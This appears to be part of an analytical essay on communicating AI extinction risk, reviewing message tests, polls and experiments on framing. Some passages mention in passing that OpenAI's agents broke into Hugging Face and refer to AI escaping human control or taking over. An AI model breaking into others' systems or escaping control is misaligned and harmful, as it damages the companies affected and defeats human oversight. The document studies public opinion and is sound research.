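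The lack of personal reference better fits the success of the messages about jobs and children. But inequality and mental health are near-term harms too, and messages about them ranked near the bottom with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that economic pressure helped the jobs messages and that worries about global security helped the weapons messages. Those explanations depend more on what concerned people in October 2025 than on how near each danger was.

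### Relative appeal and actual persuasion

The test by Trippenbach and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". It had no control group that saw no message, so it cannot show whether the extinction messages raised people's concern, lowered it or left it unchanged. It also did not measure whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative. Respondents compared messages, and people are often wrong about what would move them to act.

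The organizations behind the study also have a stake in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, which campaigns on AI, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Three months before the message test, Seismic had announced that people saw AI as a threat to their lives "in deeply personal ways". The result therefore supported a strategy that Seismic already favored. However, it differed from the researchers' own experience, since they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

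A forced choice also separates messages that a campaign could combine. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions to messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ends with people causing a catastrophe in the future. Engagious reports that this story worked with all four groups. Catastrophe may therefore be more persuasive as the last step of an argument than as a message on its own, although dial tests measure immediate reactions and not lasting beliefs.

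### What the FrameWorks experiments add

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on experiments with control groups. FrameWorks is an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its research, which included interviews and focus groups, involved 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. FrameWorks randomly assigned participants either to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing, then asked everyone the same questions.

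Some messages defined AI, explained how people build it, or described how it can reproduce bias. Others appealed to fairness, rights, justice or responsibility, or blamed powerful corporations. None was about extinction, and none focused on job loss or harm to children. The questions covered people's understanding of bias, their misconceptions about AI, their support for regulation, their confidence that society could reduce bias, and how much they cared about the issue.

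The effects that FrameWorks Institute charts are small, and all of them concern understanding:

- A message that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent relative to the control group. A version about bias that left out power raised it by less than 2 percent.
- A message that AI amplifies society's biases lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4 percent.
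- Two messages about the people involved in building AI lowered agreement that AI does not need humans by about 4 and 6 percent.

FrameWorks measured support for regulation and how much people cared, but it does not chart any effect on either. The experiments therefore show that a short message can correct a belief, but not that it can make people care about an issue or act on it. In the October 2025 test, the theme closest to these messages was inequality, which ranked among the bottom three. A theme can thus place low in a forced ranking even if messages about it measurably change what people believe.

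FrameWorks never compared near-term harm frames with the extinction frame, so these experiments cannot show whether near-term harm frames work better. They also ended two months before CAIS released its statement. AI has changed since then. FrameWorks recommends defining it as a computer process for finding patterns in data, which leaves out a great deal now that agents can break into other companies' systems.

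### Familiar stories that people can dismiss

Extinction came up in the FrameWorks Institute's interviews and focus groups, where some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. FrameWorks treats this fear as a misconception to correct. When its interviewers explained that AI has no awareness or consciousness, these participants seemed reassured.

That reaction bears on narrative fidelity, the fit between a frame and the culture's familiar stories. In films such as *The Terminator*, machines usually become conscious and turn on their makers. Someone who pictures the danger that way may stop worrying on learning that AI isn't conscious. But the argument for extinction risk depends on what capable systems do to achieve their goals, whether or not they are conscious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not need to be conscious to do so.

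Science fiction helps the warning by letting people picture an event that has never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it also does harm, because audiences who recognize killer robots and heroic rescues may dismiss an AI takeover as fiction. They did not test this, and few people in Rethink Priorities' sample gave it as a reason for disagreeing.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) provide some evidence of how closely the two are linked. They analyzed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, mostly published between 2018 and 2023. They represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists, and then identified clusters of related words. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

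In the newspapers, the words nearest to the cluster labeled "Dystopia" were almost all variants of "science fiction" and "dystopian". On Twitter, the words nearest to the cluster labeled "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The clusters show which words writers used in similar ways but cannot show whether readers took the danger less seriously as a result.

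In the interviews, some participants used fiction to think about AI, and some tuned out dramatic warnings. One participant, whom Anthis and colleagues call Charles, hoped that people would stay in command of computers as they do in *Star Trek* and not become dependent on them as in *WALL-E*. Another, Sergio, reacted to words like "catastrophic" by saying "I switch off completely". Anthis and colleagues suggest that decades of films have deeply embedded the picture of AI as humanlike science fiction technology. If so, campaigners cannot avoid the association just by leaving robots out of their messages.

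Frames about near-term harm can draw on stories that people regard as history. Deepak, an Indian data scientist, compared AI companies to the British colonial traders who bought cheap Indian cotton and destroyed the local textile industry. Trippenbach and colleagues think that years of reporting on social media's harm to young people have prepared the public to believe warnings about chatbots and children. These stories also give the audience a recognizable culprit.

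A near-term frame can still clash with what people assume about technology. FrameWorks found that Americans tend to see AI as objective and to blame its harms on individuals who misuse it. A warning about built-in bias is therefore harder for them to accept than a warning about machines taking jobs, which fits the widespread view of AI as humanity's rival.

### When the warning loses its remedy

Even a warning that fits its audience's beliefs can lead to the wrong response. Anthis and colleagues point out that complicated messages get shorter as they spread. For example, the argument that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly might be shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which in Benford and Snow's terms keeps the diagnosis but drops the remedy. Investors and entrepreneurs can then take the message as a reason to build faster.

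Anthis and colleagues' main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known advocates of slowing AI down. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". This is only partly an example of people taking in just the first half of a message, because OpenAI's founders seem to have taken the danger seriously and chosen a different remedy. Anthis and colleagues state that they did not measure the causal effect of frames on AI development, so the idea that extinction warnings speed it up is plausible but supported by only one striking anecdote.

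## From belief to action: competing warnings, fear and public pressure

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on September 30, found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About half of this group were very concerned and the rest somewhat concerned.

Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, asking how large the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought this was "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, though that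 harm could be much less severe than extinction.

Many of the people in Quinnipiac's 73 percent may have had malicious people in mind. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

Small changes in wording make these polls a poor guide to trends. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 adult citizens in February and March whether "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. This result does not show that concern rose by 32 points in seven months. Polls on the pace of AI have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 percent in February, YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May, and an Associated Press-NORC poll released in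 October found 64 percent.

Politico's pollsters also asked about motives, which the 2023 surveys did not cover. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. Apparently, people can distrust AI executives and still think their warnings are sincere.

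### A rise among liberals

In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and it has asked the question repeatedly since. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

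Concern may have dipped before it rose. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, with very similar wording, in which only 36 percent were concerned. This was lower than the 2023 figure for either liberals or conservatives. YouGov (2025) then reported that concern had increased since March 2025.

These results weaken Trippenbach and colleagues' November 2025 claim that there was "no strong evidence for growing public concern" about existential risks. YouGov's 2025 figures already counted against it, and by fall 2026 it was wrong about liberals, though it still described conservatives well.

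A reader of *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the YouGov question does not make clear whether respondents should take into account how likely they think extinction is. But this ambiguity was there in both years, so it probably does not explain the rise.

The polls also cannot show that extinction warnings caused the rise, because YouGov's figures do not separate people who had heard the warnings from people who had not. Over the same three years, AI became far more capable and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which could also have contributed to the rise.

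The gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that party loyalty played a part. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and conservatives may have followed his lead. In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). By September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If so, who was speaking mattered at least as much as how they framed the danger.

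### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Hanna and Bender's objection that extinction warnings are a distraction has had prominent support. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The objection depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers separately. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that success may also have caused the worry about extinction. Even if the talk attracted money, more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms.

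In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the narrower claim that reading about extinction makes individuals less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

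Participants were split into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

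Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, and a dash means their article gives no estimate.

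| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

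The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only estimate that supports the distraction claim is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. In February, the extinction headlines even made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms. The experiments do not rule out a small distraction effect, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

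In the June experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of both about equally. The similar impact ratings are strange if participants took "existential" to mean the end of humanity. Perhaps they rated every serious outcome near the top of the scale, or did not picture literal extinction.

Ratings also don't limit the total concern a person can express, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions. Responses to five headlines read in one sitting cannot settle those questions or show how years of such coverage would affect readers.

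The 2026 polls fit the finding about individuals. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who were asked to choose leaned toward economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI escaping human control.

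### Frightening articles, hopeful articles and a Harvard lecture

Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, compared fearful and hopeful warnings in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. She probably ran it in 2023, since it copies questions from Rethink Priorities polls of that year. If so, her participants were used to much weaker AI than people are now.

She randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it got out of control. One covered only the risks, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

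The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of its readers gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

The results for regulation were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would approve AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's result partly to readers finding it more credible and having more faith that regulation would work. Readers who felt more fear also supported regulation more.

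Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people somewhat more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. The researcher did not check whether they did. She used only one article for each tone, so something else about the articles could explain the differences, and she cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

A live event can present a longer argument than an article can. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matched surveys before and after.

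Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

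People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

The audience had chosen to hear a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent already agreed with the CAIS statement when they arrived. There was no control group, so some people may have changed their answers because they saw the same questions twice, or because they felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. The event probably changed some minds that evening, but it is not known how long the change lasted or what anyone did about it.

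### Severity, urgency, efficacy and duty

A person can believe a warning and still do nothing. Benford studied this problem among American campaigners for nuclear disarmament in the 1980s and identified four kinds of reasons to act, which he called vocabularies of motive. *Prognostic Framing*, part of an Indian online course from NPTEL, defines severity as how dangerous the threat is, urgency as how soon people must deal with it, efficacy as their sense of power to do something about it, and propriety as their duty to act.

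Stressing how severe and urgent a threat is can weaken people's belief that they can stop it. Benford and Snow recount that this happened to activists warning of the nuclear threat, who compensated by developing an elaborate language of duty. Someone who feels obliged to protest can keep protesting even when success looks unlikely.

Benford found this among the activists spreading the message, not among the people who heard it. It is therefore a direct warning about burnout in AI campaigns, but only a hint about why the public doesn't take part.

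AI extinction warnings tend to stress severity and often urgency, but they may do little to give people a sense of efficacy. The CAIS statement, for example, did not ask anyone to act.

Americans support some remedies. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent favored continuing. But people can support a remedy without believing that anyone will deliver it. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI.

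Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, then said, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it". Neither the near-term worry nor the familiar extinction story made him feel able to act. A warning about jobs may therefore need a believable remedy as much as a warning about extinction does.

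Johanna's experiment supports part of this account, since people with more faith in regulation were more likely to support it. But a person might believe that regulation would work and still doubt that a campaign could win it, or that one more signature would matter. She did not ask about those doubts, which are closer to what Benford meant by efficacy.

Duty is harder to assess because neither Johanna's articles nor the Harvard survey tested an appeal to it. Employees who give up money to speak out, such as Kokotajlo, seem to act from duty. The public might respond to appeals to their duty to children or future generations, who already matter to the people Seismic calls World Guardians, but this is a guess.

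### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25 percent thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

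About 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top. That is roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, compared with 6 percent of all voters, so in this poll expecting extinction made almost no difference to how highly voters ranked AI as an issue.

The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because they could name only two issues, and someone who chose prices and health care may also care about AI. Still, the result is more extreme than the gap between agreement and daily worry that Rethink Priorities found in 2023.

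Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, politicians and organized interests mostly decide the policy. They wrote in 2025 that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced mass mobilization. YouGov's later figures do not refute that, because they measure concern rather than action.

The nuclear movement had a similar difficulty. Meyer writes that an issue's public visibility is not necessarily connected to its urgency. Most of the time, experts ran nuclear policy while committed activists tried and failed to interest a wider public. Occasionally, with extraordinary effort, the activists succeeded and won modest reforms.

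Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll for The Argument, feared that only a crisis would make AI a higher priority for the public. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. The break-in at Hugging Face came a month after their poll, so the poll cannot show whether it was that kind of crisis. In September, after the break-in, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March.

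Some opposition to AI had already reached electoral politics by then, though not mainly over extinction. Fortune reported in October that data centers had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. Local officials can refuse to permit a data center, so voters who oppose one know whom to blame and what to demand, while people who want to prevent extinction have no comparably local target.
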